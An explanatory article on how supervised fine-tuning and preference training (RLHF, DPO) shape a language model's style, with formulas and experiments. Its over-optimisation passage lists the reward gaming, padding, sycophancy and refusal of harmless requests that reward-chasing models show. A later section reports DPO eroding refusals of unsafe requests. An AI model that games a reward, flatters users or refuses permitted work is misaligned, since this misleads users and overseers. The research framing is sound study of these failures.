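# Why preference feedback on whole responses shapes a language model's style more reliably than supervised fine-tuning

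## Imitation, preference feedback and the claim about style

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and two methods have the most influence on how the assistant talks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, written by people or other models, until it predicts them well. In preference training, it trains on judgements of which response to a prompt is better. The best-known kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI made the standard approach with its InstructGPT models in 2022.

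Many developers of language models credit preference training with the style of today's assistants. Style here means an answer's tone, length, layout, word choice and manner towards the user, but not the claims it makes. These developers also think that supervised fine-tuning produces a less reliable style, and that preference-trained behaviour carries over better to kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. Others think supervised fine-tuning would work as well if the examples were good enough. Finished products don't show who is right, because developers usually apply both methods, one after the other.

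### One prompt at different stages of training

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer a user.

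Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush as governor of Florida and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, treats the fragment as a question. It replies in a full sentence that Bush was president in 2006, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

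Both outputs contain the right name, so they differ almost entirely in form. The pair does not show the effect of RLHF alone, because Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million comparisons, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert attributes the question-and-answer format to SFT. A model whose training stopped after SFT would therefore probably give much the same reply about President Bush, although Lambert prints no such reply for comparison.

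Lambert's other example, which comes closer to style, sets a blunt reply beside a warm one to a user panicking about a presentation. The replies illustrate two manners and are not the outputs of two named models, so they cannot show which training method produces which manner. We can still infer what each stage of training would contribute. A base model might carry on the user's anxious message. An SFT model would answer in the manner of the example answers to similar messages. Preference training would make whichever reply the judges had picked more likely. A third sample reply, to someone with a talk to give the next day, opens with "Absolutely" and continues with bullet points under numbered headings, a style most users now recognise.

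### What each method rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here the policy π is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

For SFT, developers collect demonstrations. One of Lambert's has the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" and a three-line poem as the answer. Training then minimises this quantity, the SFT loss:

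L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the example answer. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the total by making the writer's exact words more probable. This is the pretraining loss without the prompt's tokens. It gives no extra weight to the tokens that determine the poem's quality, and it doesn't compare the poem with a worse one.

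Preference training starts from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In one of Lambert's pairs, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response explains Rayleigh scattering, and the rejected one mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The judge may be a person or, often nowadays, another AI model. Developers use a large set of such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

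P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

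In RLHF proper, the policy then writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT's case, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model produced by SFT. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's responses. The weight β controls the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows larger changes.

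The policy that maximises this objective is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores β higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. If β is halved, the same difference in score multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The result also depends heavily on the reference model, because a response that the reference model gives almost no probability needs a very high score to become common.

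Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same optimum with no separate reward model. The trick is to run the solution backwards. If the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward, then the reward equals β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, as Bradley-Terry does. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

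L_DPO = − log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its starting probability. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, most open models considered "aligned" had only been through SFT, because many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF. DPO was far simpler and cheaper, and he estimates that it reached roughly 80% or more of the final performance.

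### Lambert's claim

Lambert, who has used these methods to build several open models, including Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo, makes the case for preference training in his book. He argues that SFT updates the model per token, training it to produce particular next tokens when the preceding text resembles the training examples, while RLHF updates it at the level of the whole response. In his account, RLHF shows the model what a better response looks like and what to avoid, rather than giving it one specific response to copy. He adds that RLHF generalises "far better across domains" than SFT, and cites two studies for this.

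Some sources state that last claim more strongly than others. According to the summary of the book's first chapter from its publisher, Manning, RLHF "often" generalises more effectively than instruction tuning alone, which is much easier to defend. A newsletter post on the print edition, Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, uses the sharper wording "RL generalizes when SFT forgets". But forgetting is different from poor generalisation. A model can lose old abilities during SFT and still apply its new style everywhere, or keep them all and apply the new style only to prompts like those in its examples.

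Early critics dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", a change to the surface of a model whose real abilities came from pretraining. In an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert agrees that style is central to what RLHF does, but argues that style affects how capable a model is in use, as well as how pleasant it is.

His contrast between "per-token" and "response-level" needs some care, because both methods act on tokens and whole responses at once. The SFT loss sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens, which gives the negative log-probability of the whole example, since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of the two log-ratios inside the DPO loss is also a sum over tokens, although the loss itself is not, because it passes the difference between them through σ. The methods differ in that SFT treats every token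 of the example as a correct answer, given the writer's own preceding words, while in preference training a single judgement about the complete response determines whether its tokens as a group become more or less likely.

Lambert attaches several caveats. RLHF costs far more than SFT in computing, data and time. It usually requires a reward model, and practice in building reward models is less settled. And it needs a strong starting model, so it cannot replace SFT; in the course he describes SFT as the foundation that preference training builds on. The caveat with the most bearing on style is over-optimisation. A reward model is only a stand-in for what users want, and a policy that pursues its score hard enough will find the places where the two part company. Lambert lists the usual symptoms:

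- scores that keep rising while real quality falls
- padded answers, because longer ones score higher
- sycophancy, which is agreement with or flattery of the user at the expense of accuracy
- refusals of harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process

He calls the KL penalty the main defence but does not think it removes the problem. Most of the items on that list are matters of style, so if preference training shapes style more reliably than SFT does, it also shapes these bad habits reliably.

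### Four differences at once

Even if a preference-trained model has a more consistent style than an SFT model, it would still be unclear why, because the usual comparison changes four things at once.

- **Contrast.** SFT shows one answer per prompt. Preference training sets a better answer against a worse one.
- **The unit of feedback.** SFT asks for a match token by token. Preference training applies one score or verdict to the complete answer.
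- **Who wrote the answers.** SFT examples normally come from other writers or models (off-policy data). In RLHF the model trains on responses sampled from the model in training (on-policy data).
- **What people contribute.** For SFT they write answers. For preference training they judge them, which Lambert considers the easier task: plenty of readers can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write a good one.

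The differences don't have to travel together. Lambert compares RLHF and DPO with a simpler method, rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and developers then run ordinary SFT on the winners. His comparison covers which methods need a reward model and which use the model's own outputs. Adding SFT, and reading the remaining entries off the formulas above, gives this:

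| Method | Worse answers affect the update | Score for the whole answer | Model's own outputs | People supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on written examples | No | No | No | Answers |
| Rejection sampling | No | Yes, to select the best | Yes | Judgements |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Yes | Implicit | No | Judgements |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes, through low scores | Yes | Yes | Judgements |

The middle rows help tell the explanations apart. Rejection sampling ends with plain imitation, so if it matched full RLHF on style, contrast could hardly be the main cause. If DPO on other models' answers matched full RLHF, the model's own outputs could not matter much. On overall performance, Lambert thinks reinforcement learning generally does better but calls the evidence mixed.

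There are three rival explanations, each based on one of these differences. According to the first, a pair of answers shows which way to improve, which a single example cannot do. According to the second, scoring whole answers combines the tastes of many judges into one standard and applies it to everything the model writes. The advantage of having people judge answers rather than write them mostly falls under this explanation, because a reward model can combine judgments from people who would each have written something different. On the third, what matters is that the feedback is on the model's own outputs, because feedback helps most when it concerns things the model tends to write.

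Another view, best known from LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023), is that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, the style is already in the base model, and a modest set of well-chosen examples should be enough to bring it out. Lambert partly agrees. He thinks the base model limits what post-training can achieve and that post-training brings out abilities already there, but he considers this difficult and finds that simple recipes leave much of a model's ability unused.

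## First position: the contrast between two answers teaches a direction

After ChatGPT's release, Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, was puzzled about why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations, which is much easier to do. The first argument that persuaded him, at least partly, is that demonstrations can only show a model what is right, while judgements can also show it what is wrong. Another common explanation is that SFT penalises a model for departing from the writer's exact wording, even when its own wording is just as good. Goldberg finds this intuitive but unconvincing, since supervised training works well in practice.

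His reasoning comes from learning theory. A teacher who only gives examples controls everything the learner sees, and can leave it with a false rule by withholding the examples that contradict it. The teacher can no longer do this once the learner can propose its own answers and be told truthfully whether they are right.

The same problem arises with style. Suppose all of a developer's example answers are friendly and also end with a question to the user. The examples don't show which habit the developer wanted, so a model trained on them will probably pick up both. A judge who compares two friendly answers and prefers the one without the closing question supplies the missing information.

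Goldberg counts this as only part of the case for reinforcement learning. His core argument, taken from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, is that training a model to imitate answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support teaches it to make things up. The learning-theory argument also assumes that the learner gets verdicts on its own proposals. A fixed set of pairs written by other models doesn't provide those verdicts, and whoever selects the rejected answers controls what the model learns, much as a demonstrator would. The essay therefore supports training on the model's own outputs as well as contrast. We can isolate the effect of contrast by looking at how each method changes the model's parameters.

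### The two updates

Training moves the parameters θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For SFT on an example answer y⁺, that step is

Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(y⁺|x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The step makes the example more probable. At any position in the text, its effect on the model's raw scores for the next token is simple. If the example's token had probability p, its score gets a push upwards of size 1 − p, and every other token gets a push downwards equal to its own probability. So SFT does lower the alternatives, but it takes no account of their merits. A good synonym and a rude word that were equally probable get the same push.

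For DPO, call the quantity inside σ in the loss the margin, u. It measures how far the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began, scaled by β. The derivative of the loss, −log σ(u), with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of u. That leaves

Δθ ∝ β σ(−u) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ]

The bracket contains the SFT step for the chosen answer minus the SFT step for the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight that starts at 0.5 in training, falls to about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by a margin of 3, and rises to about 0.95 when it trails by 3, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

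The subtraction removes whatever the two answers have in common. If both open with the same twenty words, those words add the same terms to each half of the bracket and cancel, whereas in SFT they count as much as any others. A pair that differs only in warmth therefore teaches the model warmth without also teaching it the writer's vocabulary, opinions and mistakes. This is the main theoretical argument for contrast as an explanation of style.

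DPO still learns a reward model, as Lambert points out, and its implicit score covers the whole answer. Any experiment that compares DPO with SFT therefore tests the combined effect of contrast and whole-answer feedback.

### A worked example with headings

The following is an illustration and not a description of any real model. Suppose that answers differ only in how many bold headings they have, s, and that the policy is

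π(s) = h(s) · e^(θs) / Z(θ)

Here h(s) describes the model's fixed starting habits, θ is the single parameter that training can change, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger θ means more headings. Taking logarithms gives log π(s) = log h(s) + θs − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) turns out to be the model's current average number of headings, m. The two gradients are then

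- SFT: s − m
- DPO, leaving out the weight: (s⁺ − m) − (s⁻ − m) = s⁺ − s⁻

If the model averages 5.9 headings per answer, imitating an answer with 3 headings gives a gradient of 3 − 5.9 = −2.9, so θ falls until the average reaches 3. Preferring an answer with 3 headings to one with 2 gives a gradient of (3 − 5.9) − (2 − 5.9) = +1, so θ rises. The model's average cancels out, so this gradient would still be positive if the average were 10 or 50.

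Nothing in this example stops the rise at 3. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(θ − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the starting value of θ. This loss keeps falling as θ grows, so it has no minimum. The weight makes the steps progressively smaller but never reverses them. If the judges disagreed, the rise would have a stopping point. For example, if 27% of them preferred the answer with 2 headings, the loss would be lowest at β(θ − θ₀) = 1. Pairs on which the judges are unanimous have no such limit. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats an earlier finding that DPO performs poorly when preferences are nearly deterministic and needs further regularisation.

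### The heading experiment

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran almost the same test on a real model in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, and the numbers above come from that test. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data and added a request for bolded sections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote answers with a specified number of headings, and a program checked the number. They trained the same model on 16,384 data points built from these answers and counted the headings in its responses to new prompts. The fourth column below gives the gradient from the worked example.

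| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Gradient in the worked example | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | +3.1 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | −2.9 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | −3.9 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | +1 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6.1 |

Every change goes in the direction that the gradient predicts. In the paper's printed example, the count goes from 5 to 89, with nearly every word in bold. The reversed pairs and the equal pairs serve as controls, and they show that DPO doesn't multiply headings by itself. The comparison with SFT is a clean test of what the rejected answer adds, because the SFT run on 3 headings also used answers of the same kind from the same writer. The quality and authorship of the chosen answers therefore can't explain why one method ended at 4.4 and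 the other at 81.1.

However, every prompt in the experiment asked for bold sections, so we can't tell from it whether the habit would spread to prompts that didn't ask for them. Geng and colleagues also tried eight combinations of learning rate and β for DPO and kept the one that did best on a validation set, but they didn't say how they measured "best". If they chose by the number of headings, 81.1 is the most extreme of several results.

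The SFT run on examples with 9 headings is harder to explain. In the worked example, the average should climb to 9 and stay there, but in this run it rose to 24.6, and Geng and colleagues don't explain why. A few runaway responses may have distorted the average. If eleven responses in twelve had 9 headings and the twelfth got stuck in a loop and produced about 200, the average would be about 24.6. Or the model may have learned to begin headings more often without learning when to stop. Either way, imitation can also overshoot its examples, but only contrast increased the number of headings when both answers had fewer than the model already used.

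### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

Geng and colleagues think the heading result is one case of a general hypothesis, which they call the delta learning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even when it could already write something better than either.

Their first test used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained two Llama models on the rest. In a stricter test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using its own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the smaller 3B model's answers as the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than what the model already wrote. The table gives the 8B model's average over eight standard benchmarks.

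| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the weak chosen answers | 56.1 |
| DPO, weak answers over weaker ones | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The order of the results fits the hypothesis, but the loss from imitation was much larger than the gains from contrast. SFT on weak answers lowered the model's score by 7.8 points, while training on the contrast between answers raised it by 0.6 in one test and 0.4 in the other. Gains that small could be partly due to chance in a single run, although the 3B model, trained on the same weak pairs, gained 1.2 points from contrast and lost 3.8 from SFT.

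Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics and coding, which have little to do with style. AlpacaEval 2 comes closest to measuring style, because an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The 8B model's win rate started at 24.9%, fell to 8.9% after SFT on the weak answers, and rose to 26.3% after DPO on the weak pairs. The judge responds to content as well as style, but the result at least shows that imitating weak answers made the model's answers much worse as a reader would see them, and that DPO on the weak pairs did not.

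The most practical test used Tülu 3, whose developers built their preference data from the responses of strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but had Qwen 2.5 3B write all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write all the rejected ones. They used no judge, assuming that the larger model usually answers better. The starting model averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. Training on the original preference data raised the average to 63.0, and training on the Qwen pairs raised it to 63.4, even though GPT-4o graded the chosen answers in the Qwen pairs lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. Training on the Qwen pairs also gave a slightly higher score on AlpacaEval 2, 36.1% against 32.8%.

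The quality of the chosen answers still matters up to a point. Geng and colleagues trained the same starting model on 21 pairings of Qwen models of different sizes. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. When the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one in training, the gains were smaller than expected from the gap. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones helped more than SFT on the 72B model's answers. That comparison somewhat favors DPO, because the starting model had already been through extensive SFT and may have had little left to gain from more.

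### Why a difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler model, one that sorts points into two classes. This model, the student, is a high-dimensional vector θ, and it is more accurate the closer its direction is to that of the true vector θ*. Two other classifiers act as teachers, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's.

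On any point x where the teachers agree, the update is zero. Where they disagree, the update is the difference between their labels times x. It doesn't depend on the student, just as the DPO gradient above doesn't depend on the average number of headings. Over many points, the student moves on average along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. The component of this movement along θ* is proportional to the gap in the teachers' accuracy, measured by how closely each arrow lines up with θ*. This gap is positive no matter how poor both teachers are.

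The rest of the movement is error. In a space with many dimensions, two random errors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the teachers' errors seldom reinforce the student's. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would help a student that is 80% accurate. The proof also requires training to stop before the teachers' errors build up and outweigh the gain.

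How well this carries over to language models depends largely on whether errors are random, and models trained on similar text are unlikely to have independent faults. Faults that both teachers share cancel out, but if the better teacher has more of a fault than the weaker one, a student that already has that fault gets worse. For example, a stronger model that also pads its answers more would make a wordy student wordier.

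Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, applies it in a full training recipe. The developers took completions that were no longer useful to train on directly, paired them with even worse ones, and got a useful training signal by running DPO on the pairs. This is evidence that developers find the method practical, but it isn't an independent replication, because several of Geng's co-authors work at the same institute.

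*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average changes of +0.15, +1.64 and −1.02 points over seven benchmarks when OLMo 2 1B was trained on answers from various other pairs of models. The paper describes this as consistently low performance. Geng and colleagues had gained 5 points on the 7B model of the same family. The smaller model or the choice of models that wrote the answers could account for the difference. In either case, it seems that a developer can't pick just any stronger and weaker model and expect the difference between their answers to be useful for training.

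### Answers that rise and fall together

If SFT lacks contrast, training on good answers alone should do too little to make bad ones less likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) checked this in *ORPO* by training OPT-350M, a small model, on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of paired dialogue responses. During training, they also tracked the probability of the rejected answers, which the model was not trained on. The chosen and rejected answers became more probable together, and the rejected answers sometimes ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

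Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small SFT step of size η on the chosen answer changes the rejected answer's log-probability by about η times the inner product g⁺ · g⁻, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Two replies to the same message share a topic, language and conversational form, so their gradients largely align, and training on the chosen answer also makes the rejected one more likely. This is why SFT in this experiment taught the model to write dialogue but hardly taught it which dialogue to prefer.

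Hong and colleagues' remedy was to keep the SFT loss and add a small penalty based on the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With this method, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) reached a win rate of 71.8% on the original AlpacaEval, against 48.4% with SFT alone and 50.6% with SFT followed by DPO. These comparisons are weak evidence, though the observation about rejected answers doesn't depend on them. When Hong and colleagues applied SFT and DPO to Llama 2, the results were too poor to evaluate, which suggests that their baselines weren't well tuned.

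DPO has the opposite problem, because it only has to widen the gap between the two answers and can do that while making both less probable. By the same arithmetic, a DPO step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻, which is negative when the rejected answer's gradient points the same way and is longer. This happens in the heading example, where the overshoot and the chosen answer's falling probability are the same event. With an average of 5.9, the gradients for 3 and 2 headings are −2.9 and −3.9. As θ rises, answers with 3 headings become less probable, those with 2 headings do so faster, and the probability moves to answers with more than 5.9 headings, which don't occur in any pair.

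Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can do serious harm. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model holds a vector for each token, and in their theory the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors line up best with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Subtracting cancels what the two answers share, which is also how a pair can isolate warmth. But "No" and "Never" are both negative, so here the subtraction can remove much of what made "No" a negative answer.

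Something similar happened with longer answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were most distinct, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but resulted in a lower refusal rate than filtering the pairs did.

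Other analyses suggest that the DPO loss itself pushes the rejected answer's probability down more strongly than it pushes the chosen answer's up. *SGDPO* (2025) compares how sensitive the loss is to each answer's probability, measured as a multiple of its probability under the reference model. When that multiple is 1.2 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss is three times as sensitive to the rejected answer, and the imbalance grows as training continues. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout.

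Razin and colleagues note that DPO has still improved general instruction following in many projects, so the probability that chosen answers lose must often go to answers about as good. In their tests on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more probable when they were distinct enough from the rejected ones. DPO reliably increases only the gap between the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, although it is commonly described as making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

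### What else a pair contains

Training on a pair of answers teaches the model every difference between them, including unintended ones. Geng and colleagues found an example in their own data. Qwen 2.5 3B beats the 1.5B model on most benchmarks but is easier to trick into unsafe answers. It averages 57.6 on tests of resisting such attempts, while the 1.5B model averages 71.1. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered its own score from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 preference data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so some of the drop probably comes from the prompts, but Geng and colleagues suspect that the Qwen pairs trained the model in the wrong direction on safety.

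*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tests whether a model trained on pairs of math solutions learns to prefer correct answers. The researchers trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on four sets of solutions written by a smaller model. The trained model scored 57.26% when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and 56.63% when this was reversed. The difference was only 0.63 points, so most of what the model learned from those pairs must have been something other than which final answer was right.

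This is awkward for anyone who wants to use contrast to teach correctness. It is less awkward for the claim about style, since two solutions may differ in style whichever of them is right. But it makes the direction of training depend on details of the pairs that a developer may never have examined. The best-known example is length. In real preference data, the answer that judges choose is often the longer one.

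Even a pair that differs only in the intended way does not specify how far the model should move in that direction. Geng and colleagues found that pairing Qwen 72B's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the Tülu model worse, although the chosen answers were excellent. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, and they suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. A β that holds the policy closer to the reference model, a lower learning rate or an SFT term can limit such movement, but each has to be set by trial and error. The DPO loss depends only on answers that appear in the pairs. In the heading experiment, no pair contained an answer with 80 headings, so the loss could not reflect that such answers had become the norm. In RLHF, a reward model scores the model's own responses during training, so it would at least have scored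 a response with 80 headings.

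## Second position: a score for the whole answer turns a majority taste into a consistent style

Developers collect example answers from many people, who write in different styles. According to the second explanation, a model that imitates those answers learns a mixture of the writers' habits, while a model trained to raise a score learns the habits that judges tend to prefer. An early version of this argument appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models and the chat assistants built on them.

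Many of Meta's developers initially favoured demonstrations, which they thought gave the model a denser signal. They found that a few thousand careful examples from their own vendors improved the model more than millions from third parties, and they stopped at 27,540. Data from different vendors could still produce markedly different models. When they compared 180 human answers with the SFT model's, the model's were often about as good, so they moved more of their annotators' effort to preference comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

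Their explanation is that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another. SFT teaches the model all this variation, including the habits behind the worst answers, and the model can't become better than the best writers. People comparing two answers are "arguably less subject to discrepancy". The reward model soon learns to give the worst kinds of answer low scores, and training then removes them. A chart of reward-model scores shows fewer low-scoring answers with each version of the assistant. But the training aimed to raise those scores, so the chart doesn't show whether readers also found the answers more consistent.

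The claim is only arguable because Meta gives no measure of how much its writers differed, and its judges also disagreed a good deal. When three annotators rated the same pairs of answers for helpfulness, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a statistic with a maximum of 1. The helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 63% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 81% when the annotators had called one answer significantly better and 55% when they could hardly tell the two apart.

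Single judgements are therefore noisy, and consistency has to come from pooling them. If a thousand judges mildly favour warm answers and disagree about everything else, warm answers score higher and the disagreements largely average out. SFT doesn't average styles this way, because a model trained to imitate a thousand writers learns to write like any one of them.

*Llama 2* is also somewhat relevant to the argument about contrast. Until the fourth RLHF version, Meta used only rejection sampling, which ends with ordinary SFT on the answers the reward model scored highest. The judges' comparisons had trained the reward model to give bad answers low scores, but no update to the assistant directly made those answers less likely. If the worst answers were already disappearing in those versions, selection by a score was enough to remove them. But the selected answers were the model's own outputs,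 so this doesn't separate the second explanation from the third.

### What "response level" means

Lambert contrasts response-level updates in RLHF with per-token updates in SFT, though SFT also takes the whole answer into account, since its loss is the negative log-probability of the complete example. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would produce complete answers in the same proportions as the people who wrote its training examples. The two methods differ in how much weight they give to each error.

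Suppose someone is nervous about a job interview, and a model writes a 200-token reply. The advice is good, but one 12-token sentence tells the user to stop making such a fuss. If a judge compares this reply with a version that has a kind sentence instead, the judge will reject it because of those 12 tokens. If a developer runs SFT on the kind version, that sentence supplies 12 of the 200 terms in the loss, or 6%. The other 188 concern the advice, the greeting and the punctuation.

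Six percent of the terms can still be a large part of the loss. If the model gives each of the 188 other tokens a probability of 0.9 and each token of the kind sentence 0.2, the two groups contribute almost equally to the loss, 19.8 and 19.3. But the sentence gets this weight because the model gave it a low probability, and an equally improbable surname in the advice would get the same weight per token. The SFT loss doesn't measure which words mattered to the reader. If a careless annotator had written the dismissive sentence, SFT would make it more probable in the same way.

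When DPO trains on this pair, the terms for the shared text before the sentence cancel exactly. The text after it is also identical, but its probabilities depend on the earlier text, which differs, so those terms cancel only approximately. Nearly all of the update therefore comes from the sentence that decided the verdict.

Real pairs are rarely this tidy, because judges usually compare two answers that the model wrote independently, with different words throughout, and don't mark which words mattered. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a low score makes all 200 tokens less likely, including the 188 good ones. But the good advice also appears in replies that lack the dismissive sentence and score higher. Over many samples, the updates to the advice roughly cancel, while the updates against the dismissive sentence add up. The model eventually learns what was wrong, but it needs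 many samples to learn something the judge could have pointed out immediately.

### Feedback on parts of an answer

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked judges to do this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote long answers to questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators chose the better answer in each pair, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to say why. On average, they marked 4.7 passages per answer as disliked and 0.5 as liked. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right.

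The researchers built several kinds of training data from 277 annotated answers. Human judges then made 263 comparisons between the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are given as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
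| Ordinary pairs, judged as whole answers | 1465 |
| Pairs: original and version with one passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Pairs: original and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Pairs: each step of the rewriting and the next | 1634 |

Marking passages as well as choosing an answer took only 9% longer than choosing alone. The best method's advantage over ordinary pairs is less certain than it appears in the table, since its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. An AI judge that made 2,898 comparisons put the methods in the same order and found a clearer gap, 1629 against 1376.

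This is evidence that a verdict on the whole answer isn't the best unit of feedback, at least when a developer has only a few hundred examples. But the comparison didn't isolate the unit of feedback. The models trained on rewrites had first gone through SFT on the rewritten answers, and they used a different loss function from the model trained on ordinary pairs. Their losses also still compared complete answers. A single pair with the full rewrite produced most of the gain, so the gain probably came from someone identifying the faults and the model then fixing them. SFT on the same rewrites produced no gain, which fits the argument for contrast.

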